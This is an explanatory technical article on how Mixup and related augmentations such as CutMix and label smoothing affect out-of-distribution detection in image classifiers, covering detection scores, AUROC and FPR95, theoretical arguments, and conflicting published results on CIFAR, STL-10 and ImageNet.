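# How Mixup training affects out-of-distribution detection

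## What Mixup does and how out-of-distribution detection is measured

Mixup trains an image classifier on blends of two images instead of on the images themselves. *mixup* (Zhang, Cisse and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method, which usually raises accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, it cut the error of one standard network from 25.6% to 21.1%.

A classifier assigns one of a fixed list of classes to every image it receives, even an image of something that is not on the list. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection uses the same classifier to flag such inputs so that a system can refuse them or pass them to a person. Inputs from the same distribution and classes as the training data are in-distribution (ID); the rest are OOD.

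Researchers disagree about how Mixup affects out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. *On Mixup Training* (Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues, 2019) found that Mixup made networks less prone to overconfidence on OOD images, whereas *RegMixup* (Pinto, Yang and colleagues, 2022) found that it made detection much worse. Comparing such findings requires knowing what each team mixed, how strongly, and what it measured.

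### Blending images and labels

Plain training gives the network one image at a time with a one-hot label, a list of numbers with 1 for the true class and 0 for every other. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true class. Mixup picks two training examples at random, (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), and trains on

x̃ = λx₁ + (1−λ)x₂

ỹ = λy₁ + (1−λ)y₂

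where x stands for the pixel values, y for the label and λ for a weight between 0 and 1. If x₁ shows a dog, x₂ a cat and λ is 0.7, each pixel of the blend is seven parts dog to three parts cat, and the label is 0.7 dog, 0.3 cat. The loss on the blend is 0.7 times the dog loss plus 0.3 times the cat loss, and it is lowest when the network outputs exactly those two probabilities.

The code draws one λ per batch of images and blends the batch with a shuffled copy of itself, so Mixup adds very little computation. Mixup's inventors also tried blending three or more images, which took more computation and brought no further gains. Blending only images of the same class did not produce the gains in accuracy, so blending across classes matters.

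The weight λ comes from a Beta(α, α) distribution, and α sets the mixing strength. A small α piles the draws up near 0 and 1, α = 1 makes every value equally likely, and a large α gathers them around one half. As α approaches 0, Mixup turns back into plain training. The average of λ itself is always one half, by symmetry, and so gives no information about strength. A better guide is the weight of the larger label, max(λ, 1−λ), whose average works out as

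½ + 1 / (α · 4^α · B(α, α))

with B the beta function. That gives about 0.90 at α = 0.2, 0.75 at α = 1 and 0.56 at α = 20. The first of these averages covers a lopsided spread: at α = 0.2 roughly two blends in three give one image more than 90% of the weight. At α = 1 the share is one in five, and at α = 20 practically none do. All of this holds for pairs of different classes. Two images of the same class keep a one-hot label whatever λ is, which happens to about one random pair in ten on a ten-class dataset and one in a thousand on ImageNet, the standard collection of 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

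Published experiments use quite different values of α. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues found that values from 0.1 to 0.4 helped, while large values caused underfitting; on the CIFAR datasets they used α = 1. When Pinto and colleagues searched a wider range on ImageNet, validation accuracy fell from 77.10% at α = 0.1 to 71.51% at α = 20. Their variant, RegMixup, keeps an unmixed image in the loss and uses α = 10 or 20. So, depending on the paper, "Mixup" may mean anything from adding a small amount of a second image to blending two images almost equally.

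CutMix (Yun, Han and colleagues, 2019) is one of two methods related to Mixup that recur in the literature. It pastes a rectangular patch of one image into another and weights their labels by area. Each side of the patch is √(1−λ) times the corresponding side of the image, so the patch covers a share 1−λ of the image. With λ = 0.75 and an image 224 pixels square, the patch measures 112 by 112 pixels and the host image's label has a weight of 0.75. Yun and colleagues set α to 1 throughout.

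Label smoothing changes only the label, by spreading a fixed share β of its weight evenly over all classes. Xiong, Xu and Yao give 0.1 as the typical share in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*. With ten classes, the true class then keeps a weight of 0.91 and each of the others gets 0.01. That 0.91 is close to the average for the largest weight under Mixup at α = 0.2. But label smoothing softens every image's label by the same amount, and it spreads the remaining weight over all the other classes, while Mixup puts it on one.

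### Turning a classifier into a detector

A post-hoc detector consists of a trained classifier, a score and a threshold. It computes the score for each input, accepts the input as ID if the score reaches the threshold, and flags it as OOD otherwise. The network doesn't have to be retrained, and setting the threshold requires no OOD images. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) sets it using ID data alone, at a level that accepts a high share of them. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of some 40 detection methods, notes that post-hoc methods by default assume a classifier trained with standard cross-entropy. Mixup departs from that default.

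For each image, the network's last hidden layer outputs a list of numbers called features. A linear layer turns the features into one raw score per class, the logits v₁, …, vₙ. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1, with pᵢ = exp(vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ). Detection scores differ mainly in whether they use the features, logits or probabilities.

| Score | Group | Formula |
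|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | Softmax-based | max pᵢ |
| Predictive entropy (low means ID) | Softmax-based | −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ |
| Maximum logit | Logit-based | max vᵢ |
| Energy score | Logit-based | log Σ exp(vᵢ) |
| KNN | Feature-based | minus the distance to the k-th nearest training example |
| Mahalanobis | Feature-based | minus the scaled distance to the nearest class centre |

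Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the oldest baseline here. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) showed that OOD inputs tend to get a lower top probability than correctly classified ones, even where that probability is a poor guide to the network's accuracy. Entropy measures how widely the network spreads its probability across classes. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and log n when all n classes share it equally. Because higher entropy means lower confidence, a detector that expects higher scores for in-distribution inputs has to flip its sign.

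The energy score behaves like a smoothed maximum logit, because the largest logit dominates the sum. (In the physics convention energy has the opposite sign, and some papers therefore plot "negative energy".)

The KNN score is the distance between a new image's features and their k-th nearest neighbour among the stored features of the training images. The Mahalanobis score fits a Gaussian to the features of each class and measures the distance to the nearest centre, giving more weight to directions in which the class varies little. Some scores use both features and logits. For example, NNGuide multiplies the energy score by the image's similarity to nearby training examples, and ASH reshapes the features before the network computes its logits.

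A simple identity ties the first two groups together:

log MSP = maximum logit − energy score

Adding 5 to every logit raises both terms on the right by 5, so MSP does not change, and neither does entropy. Softmax-based scores therefore discard the overall level of the logits, which logit-based scores keep. Liu and colleagues give an example from a network trained on CIFAR-10, where one ID image and one OOD image had almost the same MSP, 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. A training method that changes the level of the logits can therefore make detection with logit-based scores better or worse without affecting softmax-based ones. KNN and Mahalanobis do not use the final linear layer.

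### Metrics and test sets

The most common metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random ID input gets a more ID-like score than a random OOD input. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. AUROC needs no threshold and depends only on the order of the scores, so replacing MSP with its logarithm, for example, doesn't change it.

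FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector wrongly accepts at the threshold where it accepts 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. OpenOOD instead treats OOD inputs as the positive class, so its FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as OOD at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs. AUROC is the same under either convention, but FPR95 values are not comparable between them.

FPR95 can also improve substantially while AUROC barely improves or even gets worse. When Liu and colleagues replaced MSP with the energy score on a CIFAR-10 network, average FPR95 over six OOD datasets fell from 51.04% to 33.01%, while average AUROC rose only from 90.90% to 91.88%. On one of the six, a set of house-number photographs called SVHN, FPR95 improved by 13 points and AUROC got slightly worse. The two metrics can differ in this way because FPR95 depends on where the lowest-scoring 5% of ID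 inputs fall, while AUROC compares every pair of ID and OOD inputs.

Results also depend heavily on the choice of OOD images. Near-OOD images resemble the training classes more closely than far-OOD images do. The OpenOOD benchmark uses the pairings of training and OOD datasets below. The last column gives OpenOOD's AUROC for MSP after plain training, as a baseline.

| Training set | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | MSP AUROC, near / far |
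|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 88.03 / 90.73 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 80.27 / 77.76 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 83.34 / 90.13 |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 76.02 / 85.23 |

ImageNet-1K is the full set of 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-200 is a subset of 200. For the CIFAR datasets, the split between near and far follows content. Tiny ImageNet is near because it shows objects, as CIFAR does, while the far group contains digits, surface patterns and scenes. The benchmark's makers removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images that overlapped with CIFAR classes. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied that there is no obvious way to divide the other datasets by content, so the makers sorted them by how hard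 they were to detect in practice. The far group is not always easier to detect than the near one, and on CIFAR-100, MSP does worse on it.

In the benchmark, the AUROC of MSP on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation over three training runs of 0.25 points for near-OOD and 0.43 for far-OOD. For the energy score on far-OOD, it was 0.92. A half-point difference from a single run is therefore weak evidence that one training method is better than another. No score is best on every dataset. On near-OOD images, KNN outperforms MSP by 2.6 points for CIFAR-10 but trails it by 4.9 for ImageNet-1K, and the Mahalanobis score reaches 84.20% for CIFAR-10 but only 58.69% for CIFAR-100, so a fair test of Mixup has to keep the score and the datasets fixed and change only the training.

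### Low confidence and good ranking

Calibration and detection are different properties that are easy to confuse. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. The standard measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. This measure requires every image to belong to one of the classifier's classes, and OOD images belong to none of them. High confidence on an OOD image is therefore unwarranted, but reducing it does not necessarily improve detection.

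Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection depends on how the scores of in-distribution (ID) images compare with those of OOD images. In a hypothetical example, two models score the same four ID and four OOD images by maximum softmax probability (MSP).

| | MSP on ID images | Average | MSP on OOD images | Average | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.94, 0.88, 0.85, 0.81 | 0.87 | 15/16 = 94% |
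| Model B | 0.78, 0.74, 0.60, 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.72, 0.64, 0.58, 0.50 | 0.61 | 11/16 = 69% |

Model B's average confidence on the OOD images is 0.61, against 0.87 for model A, but model B is the worse detector. Of the 16 possible pairs of one ID and one OOD image, model A puts 15 in the right order and model B only 11, because model B's confidence fell by 0.30 on ID images and by only 0.26 on OOD images. A fixed cut-off of 0.8 would hide this from anyone who checked only the OOD images, since model B would reject all of them, but it would also reject every ID image. If all eight of model A's confidence values had dropped by 0.30, its AUROC would still be 94%.

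In real networks also, lower average confidence on OOD inputs does not always mean better detection. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested one CIFAR-10 network on photographs of scenes and on random noise. Its average confidence was higher on the noise (77%) than on the scenes (72%), yet it separated the noise from ID images slightly better, with an AUROC of 97% for the noise and 95% for the scenes.

A better-calibrated network may be hardly any better at detection. Temperature scaling, a common way to fix calibration, divides all logits by one constant, so it cannot change how inputs rank by maximum logit. In the OpenOOD results, it raised the AUROC of MSP by 0.06 to 2.3 points, depending on the dataset.

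Mixup's softened labels probably lower confidence on ID images too. Thulasidasan and colleagues found the lowest calibration error at α between 0.2 and 0.4. At higher α, overconfidence kept shrinking but calibration got worse, because the networks had become underconfident on the classes they were trained on. A test of detection should therefore measure whether, for a given α and scoring method, the scores of ID and OOD inputs overlap more than they do after plain training.

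## Why Mixup can shrink the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Mixup lowers a network's confidence, which helps detection if confidence falls more on OOD inputs than on ID inputs and harms it if the reverse happens. Researchers have argued for both outcomes.

### The argument that Mixup should help

With a one-hot label, cross-entropy loss keeps falling however far the true class's logit rises above the others, so training keeps widening the gap even after the network classifies every training image correctly. With a blended label of 0.7 dog and 0.3 cat, the loss is lowest when the dog logit exceeds the cat logit by ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, and it rises again if the gap widens further.

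Thulasidasan and colleagues tested whether blending the labels matters. They blended images as usual but gave each blend the one-hot label of the class with the larger weight. Networks trained this way did not get the calibration benefit of full Mixup, so blending the images alone does not produce it.

The effect of the label can be written exactly. Take a blend of classes 1 and 2 with weights λ and 1−λ, where class 1 has the larger weight, and let v₁ and v₂ be the network's logits for that blend. Then

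loss with blended label = loss with one-hot label + (1−λ)(v₁ − v₂)

The blended label adds a penalty on the gap between the logits of the two blended classes. *MaxSup* (2025) derives a similar penalty for label smoothing, equal to β times the gap between the true class's logit and the average logit, and extends the proof to Mixup and CutMix labels.

This penalty can help detection only if the network responds to OOD inputs much as it does to blends, so that the low confidence Mixup teaches on blends carries over to OOD inputs. There is some support for this resemblance. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) assumes, for its analysis, that the features of OOD inputs are noisy interpolations between the features of two ID classes. Xiong and colleagues compared maximum logits and found that the more even a blend was, the harder it was to tell from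 OOD images and the easier it was to tell from ID ones.

Every blend is a weighted average of training images, so Mixup provides no examples outside the region that such averages fill. Thulasidasan and colleagues also tested networks further from the training data by taking images from STL-10, a ten-class photograph dataset, and adding larger and larger steps in random directions. As the images became noisier, the plain network's confidence fell at first and then rose again, whereas the Mixup network's confidence declined gradually, much as its accuracy did. This shows an advantage on noise, but it is weaker evidence about the usual OOD test image, which is a clean photograph of something outside the training classes.

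### The argument that Mixup raises entropy everywhere

Pinto and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same soft labels, arguing that Mixup leads to high entropy on ID and OOD inputs alike. Because λ comes from a continuous distribution, the probability of drawing exactly 0 or 1 is zero. In their account, the network therefore never trains on a clean image with a one-hot label and learns to predict softened labels for every input.

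To check this, they trained a WideResNet28-10, a wide convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and picked 1,000 random pairs of images from different classes. They blended each pair at 20 evenly spaced values of λ from 0 to 1 and computed the entropy of the prediction for each of the 20,000 blends. The resulting heat map shows how many blends fall at each combination of λ and entropy. After plain training, entropy was low all the way from one image to the other, even halfway. After Mixup it was higher at almost every λ, which Pinto and colleagues read as lower confidence on ID images too. (Their own method, RegMixup, kept entropy low at the ends and high in between.)

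The heat map supports the claim that Mixup raises entropy on ID images. It contains no OOD images, so it can't show whether entropy rises less on those. Pinto and colleagues relied on the fall in AUROC they measured with the same network to support that comparison.

The argument about λ is also too strong if taken literally. Their search led them to use α = 0.3 for the CIFAR datasets, and at that value about 28% of draws give one image more than 99% of the weight. The network therefore trains on many nearly clean images with nearly one-hot labels. A network that could infer λ perfectly from the blend would still be confident on a clean image, so the high entropy must come from an imperfect fit. Thulasidasan and colleagues describe one way this can happen, called manifold intrusion, in which a blend may be close to a real image of some class but have a different, softer label. The network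 then gets conflicting targets for similar inputs. They expect this to happen more often at large α.

Mixup's labels also have an entropy of at most ln 2, or 0.69, reached when two classes are blended evenly. A prediction spread evenly over ten classes has an entropy of 2.30. An OOD image could therefore still be detected by its higher entropy if the network spreads its prediction over many classes.

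The temperatures that Pinto and colleagues fitted provide a further test. A temperature is a constant that divides all of a network's logits, and they chose it for each network to minimise calibration error. A value above 1 means the network was overconfident before the correction, and a value below 1 means it was underconfident.

| Network and training set | Temperature after plain training | Temperature after Mixup |
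|---|---|---|
| WideResNet28-10, CIFAR-10 | 1.32 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 1.51 | 0.82 |
| WideResNet28-10, CIFAR-100 | 1.33 | 1.09 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 1.42 | 1.21 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1.19 | 1.06 |

Mixup made the networks underconfident only on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet they remained slightly overconfident, but AUROC still fell in six of seven comparisons, though the average drop was smaller than on CIFAR-10. So a network can get worse at detection without becoming underconfident.

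### Why Mixup lowers the largest logit

Xiong and colleagues offer a more precise account in two propositions. The first concerns the largest logit during training. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to a logit is simply the predicted probability minus the label:

∂L/∂vⱼ = pⱼ − yⱼ

Gradient descent moves the true class's logit in the opposite direction to its gradient. Suppose the network gives the true class a probability of 0.8. With a one-hot label, the gradient is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so the next step raises the logit. With label smoothing at β = 0.1 and ten classes, the label is 0.91 and the gradient is −0.11, so the upward push is just over half as strong. Label smoothing always adds a positive amount, β(1 − 1/C), to this gradient, where C is the number of classes, so the logit always gets a weaker upward push.

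Mixup is harder to analyse because it changes the image as well as the label. On a blend labelled 0.7 dog, the network will probably give the dog class less than 0.8 to begin with, and the two changes partly offset each other. The proof in the supplement by Xiong and colleagues allows for the different logits of the blended image only through an approximation:

Mixup loss ≈ plain loss + Σₖ (yₖ − pₖ)vₖ

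where every quantity on the right belongs to the clean image. The approximation comes from Zou, Verma and colleagues (2022), in *MixupE*, who expanded the Mixup loss around the clean image and kept the first term. It requires that the training images average to zero and that the network's output scales in proportion to its input, as it does in a network of ReLU units without bias terms. It also works best when the second image has little weight, which makes it least reliable for even blends.

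Zou and colleagues multiply the extra term by an average weight for the second image, α/(2α+1). This weight is below one half because they count each blend mostly under the image that dominates it. It is 0.14 at α = 0.2 and 0.33 at α = 1. Xiong and colleagues leave out this weight, which doesn't change the sign of the result but means it no longer depends on mixing strength.

The sign is where the proof runs into trouble. Let p be the probability of the top class, assumed to be the true one, and pₖ the probabilities of the others. The approximation changes the gradient on the top logit by

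Σₖ pₖ[1 + p · ln(pₖ/p)]

summed over the other classes. Xiong and colleagues state that this is never negative, which would mean that Mixup always pushes the top logit up less than plain training does. With two classes and p = 0.6 it is indeed positive, at 0.30. At p = 0.9 it is −0.10, and the sign changes at about 0.78. With 100 classes and the remaining 0.1 spread evenly over the other 99, it is −0.51. For confident, correct predictions, then, the formula gives the opposite of the stated result.

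According to the supplement, the term is close to 0 for correct predictions and matters mainly when another class has a higher probability than the top one. But no class can be more probable than the top one, so the second claim makes sense only if the index refers to the true class.

The first proposition therefore holds for label smoothing when the top class is the true one, but not in general for Mixup. The narrower comparison given earlier does hold exactly: on the same blend, a soft label pushes the dominant class's logit up by 1−λ less than a one-hot label does. Both results describe a single update from a shared starting point, whereas training consists of many thousands of updates, and neither result involves OOD images.

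Xiong and colleagues nonetheless measured a fall in the largest logit in networks trained on ImageNet-200. Label smoothing and Mixup both lowered maximum logits substantially, while Random Erasing and TrivialAugment, two augmentations that leave the labels alone, had little effect. The Mixup networks in this experiment were trained with both Mixup at α = 0.2 and CutMix at α = 1, and in separate runs reported in the supplement, CutMix accounted for much more of the loss in AUROC than Mixup did.

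### When lower logits change the ranking

Shrinking all inputs' logits by the same percentage, as temperature scaling does, or lowering them all by a fixed amount does not change how the inputs rank by maximum logit. Uniform underconfidence therefore cannot explain worse out-of-distribution detection with the maximum logit score.

Shrinking all logits by the same factor can change how inputs rank by MSP, because MSP depends on the other logits as well as the largest. For example, an input with logits (3, 2, −5) has an MSP of 0.73, and one with logits (3, 1, 1) has an MSP of 0.79. Halving all the logits changes these to 0.62 and 0.58, which reverses the order. This reordering can help or harm detection.

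The second proposition by Xiong and colleagues covers unequal falls. Let sᵢ and sₒ be the maximum logits of a random ID and a random OOD input after plain training. Suppose that Mixup lowers them by the fractions rᵢ and rₒ. AUROC before the change is the probability that sᵢ ≥ sₒ. Afterwards it is the probability that

(1 − rᵢ)sᵢ ≥ (1 − rₒ)sₒ

Dividing both sides by 1 − rₒ gives

c · sᵢ ≥ sₒ, where c = (1 − rᵢ)/(1 − rₒ)

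If rᵢ is larger than rₒ, then c is below 1, and the effect is the same as multiplying every ID score by c and leaving the OOD scores unchanged. Provided ID scores are not negative, which Xiong and colleagues confirmed on ImageNet-200, this cannot correct any wrongly ordered pair and may reverse some correctly ordered ones. A pair flips when its OOD score lies between c · sᵢ and sᵢ, so the number of flips depends on c and on how many pairs have scores that are close together.

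A made-up example with four ID and four OOD images shows the difference between equal and unequal falls.

| | Maximum logits, ID | Maximum logits, OOD | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 16, 13, 11, 9 | 12, 10, 8, 6 | 13/16 = 81% |
| Both fall by 30% | 11.2, 9.1, 7.7, 6.3 | 8.4, 7.0, 5.6, 4.2 | 13/16 = 81% |
| ID falls by 30%, OOD by 15% | 11.2, 9.1, 7.7, 6.3 | 10.2, 8.5, 6.8, 5.1 | 10/16 = 63% |

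In the last row, c is 0.82 and three pairs flip: those that began as 13 and 12, 11 and 10, and 9 and 8. The pair of 16 and 12 keeps its order because 12 is only 75% of 16.

This algebra is sound, but it assumes that rᵢ is the same for every ID image and rₒ is the same for every OOD image. In a real network the falls vary, so a larger average fall on ID images doesn't guarantee worse detection. If the ID image at 16 dropped to 12.5 and nothing else changed, the average rᵢ would be 5.5% and rₒ would be zero, yet 13 of the 16 pairs would still be in the right order. The supplement extends the proof to varying falls, but only where the smallest fall on any ID image exceeds the largest fall on any OOD image. Xiong and colleagues observed only that maximum logits fell more on ID images as a group than on OOD images, which is a far weaker condition.

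The proposition shows how a larger fall on ID inputs than on OOD inputs can reduce AUROC. The evidence that Mixup causes such a fall is empirical and comes from experiments that used Mixup and CutMix together. The argument also applies only to logits, and the same experiments found a much smaller effect on the KNN score, which uses features.

### Why confident inputs might lose more

Neither proposition explains why ID inputs should lose more than OOD inputs. The closest thing to an explanation comes from *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024). In selective classification, a system rejects predictions that are likely to be wrong. As in OOD detection, only the ranking of scores matters.

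They start from a puzzle that applies to Mixup too. Label smoothing softens every target in the same way, so a network that fitted its targets equally well everywhere would keep the same ranking. Real networks do not fit equally well everywhere, and the gradients differ between inputs. On average, label smoothing reduces the upward push on the top logit by

β(1 − P − 1/C)

where P is the true probability that the prediction is wrong. With β = 0.1 and ten classes, the reduction is 0.09 for an image that the network is certain to get right and 0.04 for one that it gets right half the time. The best-supported predictions lose most, and the distance between them and the doubtful ones shrinks.

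When Xia and colleagues allowed only 1% error among accepted ImageNet predictions, all their label-smoothed networks had to reject nearly every image. Stronger smoothing made the ranking worse, even where it improved accuracy.

This explanation is plausible for Mixup's effect on OOD detection, but Xia and colleagues did not test it, because they excluded Mixup and CutMix for changing the labels. If ID inputs are the well-supported ones and OOD inputs are the doubtful ones, the explanation would predict the pattern that Xiong and colleagues measured. However, an OOD input has no correct class for P to refer to. Xiong and colleagues also warn that poor detection of errors need not mean poor OOD detection, and cite earlier work in which the two moved in opposite directions.

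### Doubt between known classes

A broader criticism applies to logit-based detection whatever the training method. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that logit-based scores measure uncertainty about which known label is right, while OOD detection requires knowing whether the input belongs to the training distribution. For example, a classifier of cats and dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a cat if the aeroplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs.

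A network can be uncertain about the class of an ID image and confident about the class of an OOD one. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, which makes them hard to classify although they are ID. When Li and colleagues compared such images with ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from other classes, logit-based scores reached an AUROC of only about 0.6. The scores also did no better than chance at separating ImageNet from the "striped" class of the Textures dataset, because the networks were as confident about the stripes as about ID images. Across 14 models, the FPR95 of logit-based scores averaged more than 60%.

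Mixup directly trains the first kind of uncertainty, because every blend's label divides its weight between known classes. No label means "none of these". A photograph of a dog next to a cat is the natural image most like a dog–cat blend, so Mixup should lower the network's confidence on it and move its score closer to the OOD scores. If the stripes strongly resemble only one known class, blended labels don't train the network to be less confident about them.

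How much this adds to the harm is unclear. The mismatch also exists after plain training, so it cannot by itself explain why Mixup would do worse. Some OOD images also lie between two known classes, where Mixup training is useful. A direct test would score the multi-label photographs and the OOD images with two networks that differ only in whether they were trained with Mixup. If the mismatch matters, Mixup should lower AUROC more for the multi-label photographs than for single-object ones.

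## Early training comparisons that disagreed

Between 2019 and 2023, five teams trained the same network with and without Mixup and compared how well the two versions detected OOD images. One found that Mixup helped, three found that it hurt, and one got mixed results. Detection was a side topic in most of these papers, and their experiments differ in several ways, so the disagreement is hard to trace to one cause.

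### The gain on STL-10

Thulasidasan and colleagues trained VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, on the ten classes of STL-10 with and without Mixup (α = 0.4). Their OOD inputs were photographs from ImageNet classes absent from the training data, and Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as the training images. With MSP as the score, Mixup raised AUROC from 80.57% to 83.28% on the photographs and from 73.28% to 95.93% on the noise.

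They also tried two other remedies for overconfidence. Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network ten times with random units switched off and averages the predictions, did slightly worse than plain training (78.93% on photographs and 70.57% on noise). Temperature scaling did far worse, at 56.2% and 54.2%, which is barely better than guessing, even though it made the network less confident on the unseen photographs than Mixup did.

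Thulasidasan and colleagues say this collapse happens because temperature scaling lowers confidence on ID and OOD images alike. That can't be the whole reason, because a uniform drop leaves AUROC unchanged, and in the OpenOOD benchmark temperature scaling slightly improved detection by MSP. Without another explanation for the 24-point loss, the comparison with temperature scaling is weak evidence for Mixup.

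The 2.7-point gain over plain training on photographs comes from one architecture and one training set, a limitation that Thulasidasan and colleagues acknowledge. STL-10 has only 5,000 labelled training images, compared with 50,000 in CIFAR-10, so the plain network may have overfitted badly, and other strong augmentations might have helped it just as much.

### Losses on CIFAR and ImageNet

Pinto and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion and said that it contradicted the earlier one, though they did not repeat the STL-10 experiment. They trained two networks on each CIFAR dataset and one on ImageNet, and chose α based on accuracy (0.3 for CIFAR and 0.1 for ImageNet). The table gives their AUROC values in percent, including those for CutMix from their appendix.

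| Training set | Network | OOD images | Plain | Mixup | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet28-10 | CIFAR-100 | 88.61 | 83.17 | 88.65 |
| | | SVHN | 96.00 | 87.53 | 92.25 |
| | | Tiny ImageNet | 86.44 | 84.02 | 91.70 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 88.61 | 84.24 | 85.88 |
| | | SVHN | 93.20 | 89.40 | 83.03 |
| | | Tiny ImageNet | 87.82 | 84.89 | 87.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet28-10 | CIFAR-10 | 81.06 | 78.37 | 79.06 |
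| | | SVHN | 79.68 | 78.68 | 85.22 |
| | | Tiny ImageNet | 80.99 | 80.61 | 81.07 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 79.33 | 77.02 | 77.78 |
| | | SVHN | 82.45 | 76.86 | 85.39 |
| | | Tiny ImageNet | 79.89 | 80.14 | 80.33 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | ImageNet-O | 55.97 | 55.54 | – |

Mixup lowered AUROC in 12 of the 13 comparisons. The average drop was 4.6 points for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 2.0 points for those trained on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 networks remained slightly overconfident even after Mixup. Three of the changes are smaller than half a point. Pinto and colleagues averaged their results over five runs but did not report the spread between runs, so those three are best read as no difference.

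The ImageNet result is weak evidence either way. ImageNet-O consists of images that an ordinary ResNet-50 confidently assigned to an ImageNet class, so even plain training barely beats chance on it. An ensemble of five plain networks beat the single plain network in all 12 CIFAR tests but did worse than it on ImageNet-O, at 53.29%.

The choice of score complicates the comparison. Pinto and colleagues reported whichever of several scores suited each training method best. For most methods they used a Dempster–Shafer score, which ranks images exactly as the energy score does because both depend only on the sum of the exponentials of the logits. Mixup did worse with this score, so they used predictive entropy for it instead. With the energy score, Mixup's losses in the comparison would have been larger.

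The table therefore compares two scores as well as two training methods. Using entropy for both methods would probably have made the losses slightly smaller, since Pinto and colleagues found that the two scores usually performed alike, with Dempster–Shafer slightly ahead in a few cases. Such a small advantage is unlikely to explain the 8.5-point loss on SVHN.

Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *PixMix*, also found that Mixup worsened OOD detection. They compared their own augmentation with Mixup and averaged AUROC over seven types of OOD input: two types of random noise, computer-generated blobs, textures, SVHN and two collections of scenes. Mixup lowered the average from 91.9% to 88.2% on CIFAR-10, from 77.7% to 71.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 79.7% to 72.2% on ImageNet.

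The CIFAR comparisons are flawed because weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small, was 0.0001 for Mixup and 0.0005 for every other method. Weight decay affects the size of the logits, so some of Mixup's shortfall may not be due to mixing. Hendrycks and colleagues describe no such difference for ImageNet, where Mixup's shortfall was largest.

Their results also show that Mixup improved calibration but worsened OOD detection in the same networks. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, it cut calibration error from 31.2% to 13.0%, while AUROC for OOD detection fell by 6 points.

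On ImageNet, Mixup lowered AUROC but raised the area under the precision–recall curve from 48.6% to 51.3%. The second metric gives more weight to the inputs that a detector flags first, so Mixup seems to have improved that end of the ranking and worsened the rest. A system that flags only its few most suspicious inputs might benefit from Mixup even where AUROC falls.

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed PixMix, which mixes each training image with fractals and other intricate pictures but keeps the original one-hot label. It raised AUROC to 97.0% on CIFAR-10, 89.3% on CIFAR-100 and 85.7% on ImageNet. Heavy image mixing therefore need not harm detection. But PixMix also adds pictures that Mixup doesn't use, so we can't attribute its success solely to the unmixed labels.

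### The collapse in the CutMix paper

By far the largest losses in OOD detection appear in the paper that introduced CutMix. Yun and colleagues trained PyramidNet-200, a deep convolutional network with 26.8 million parameters, on CIFAR-100 and scored images by MSP. They tried Mixup with α = 0.5 and α = 1, and also tested Cutout, which blanks out a square of each training image and leaves the label unchanged. Two of the OOD sets, LSUN and iSUN, consist of photographs of scenes.

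| OOD images | Plain | Cutout | Mixup | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 88.9 | 85.6 | 71.6 | 92.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 84.2 | 82.8 | 56.8 | 91.9 |
| LSUN, cropped | 86.5 | 85.7 | 76.3 | 90.3 |
| LSUN, resized | 86.4 | 84.0 | 59.0 | 93.7 |
| iSUN | 85.1 | 82.8 | 57.0 | 93.0 |
| Uniform noise | 89.2 | 35.6 | 0.8 | 99.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 90.7 | 24.3 | 23.4 | 99.7 |
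| Average | 87.3 | 68.7 | 49.3 | 94.4 |

The Mixup network's average AUROC was 49.3%, close to random guessing, but its AUROC on uniform noise was only 0.8%. It was more confident on nearly every noise image than on nearly every CIFAR-100 photograph, so reversing the detector's scores would have separated the two almost perfectly.

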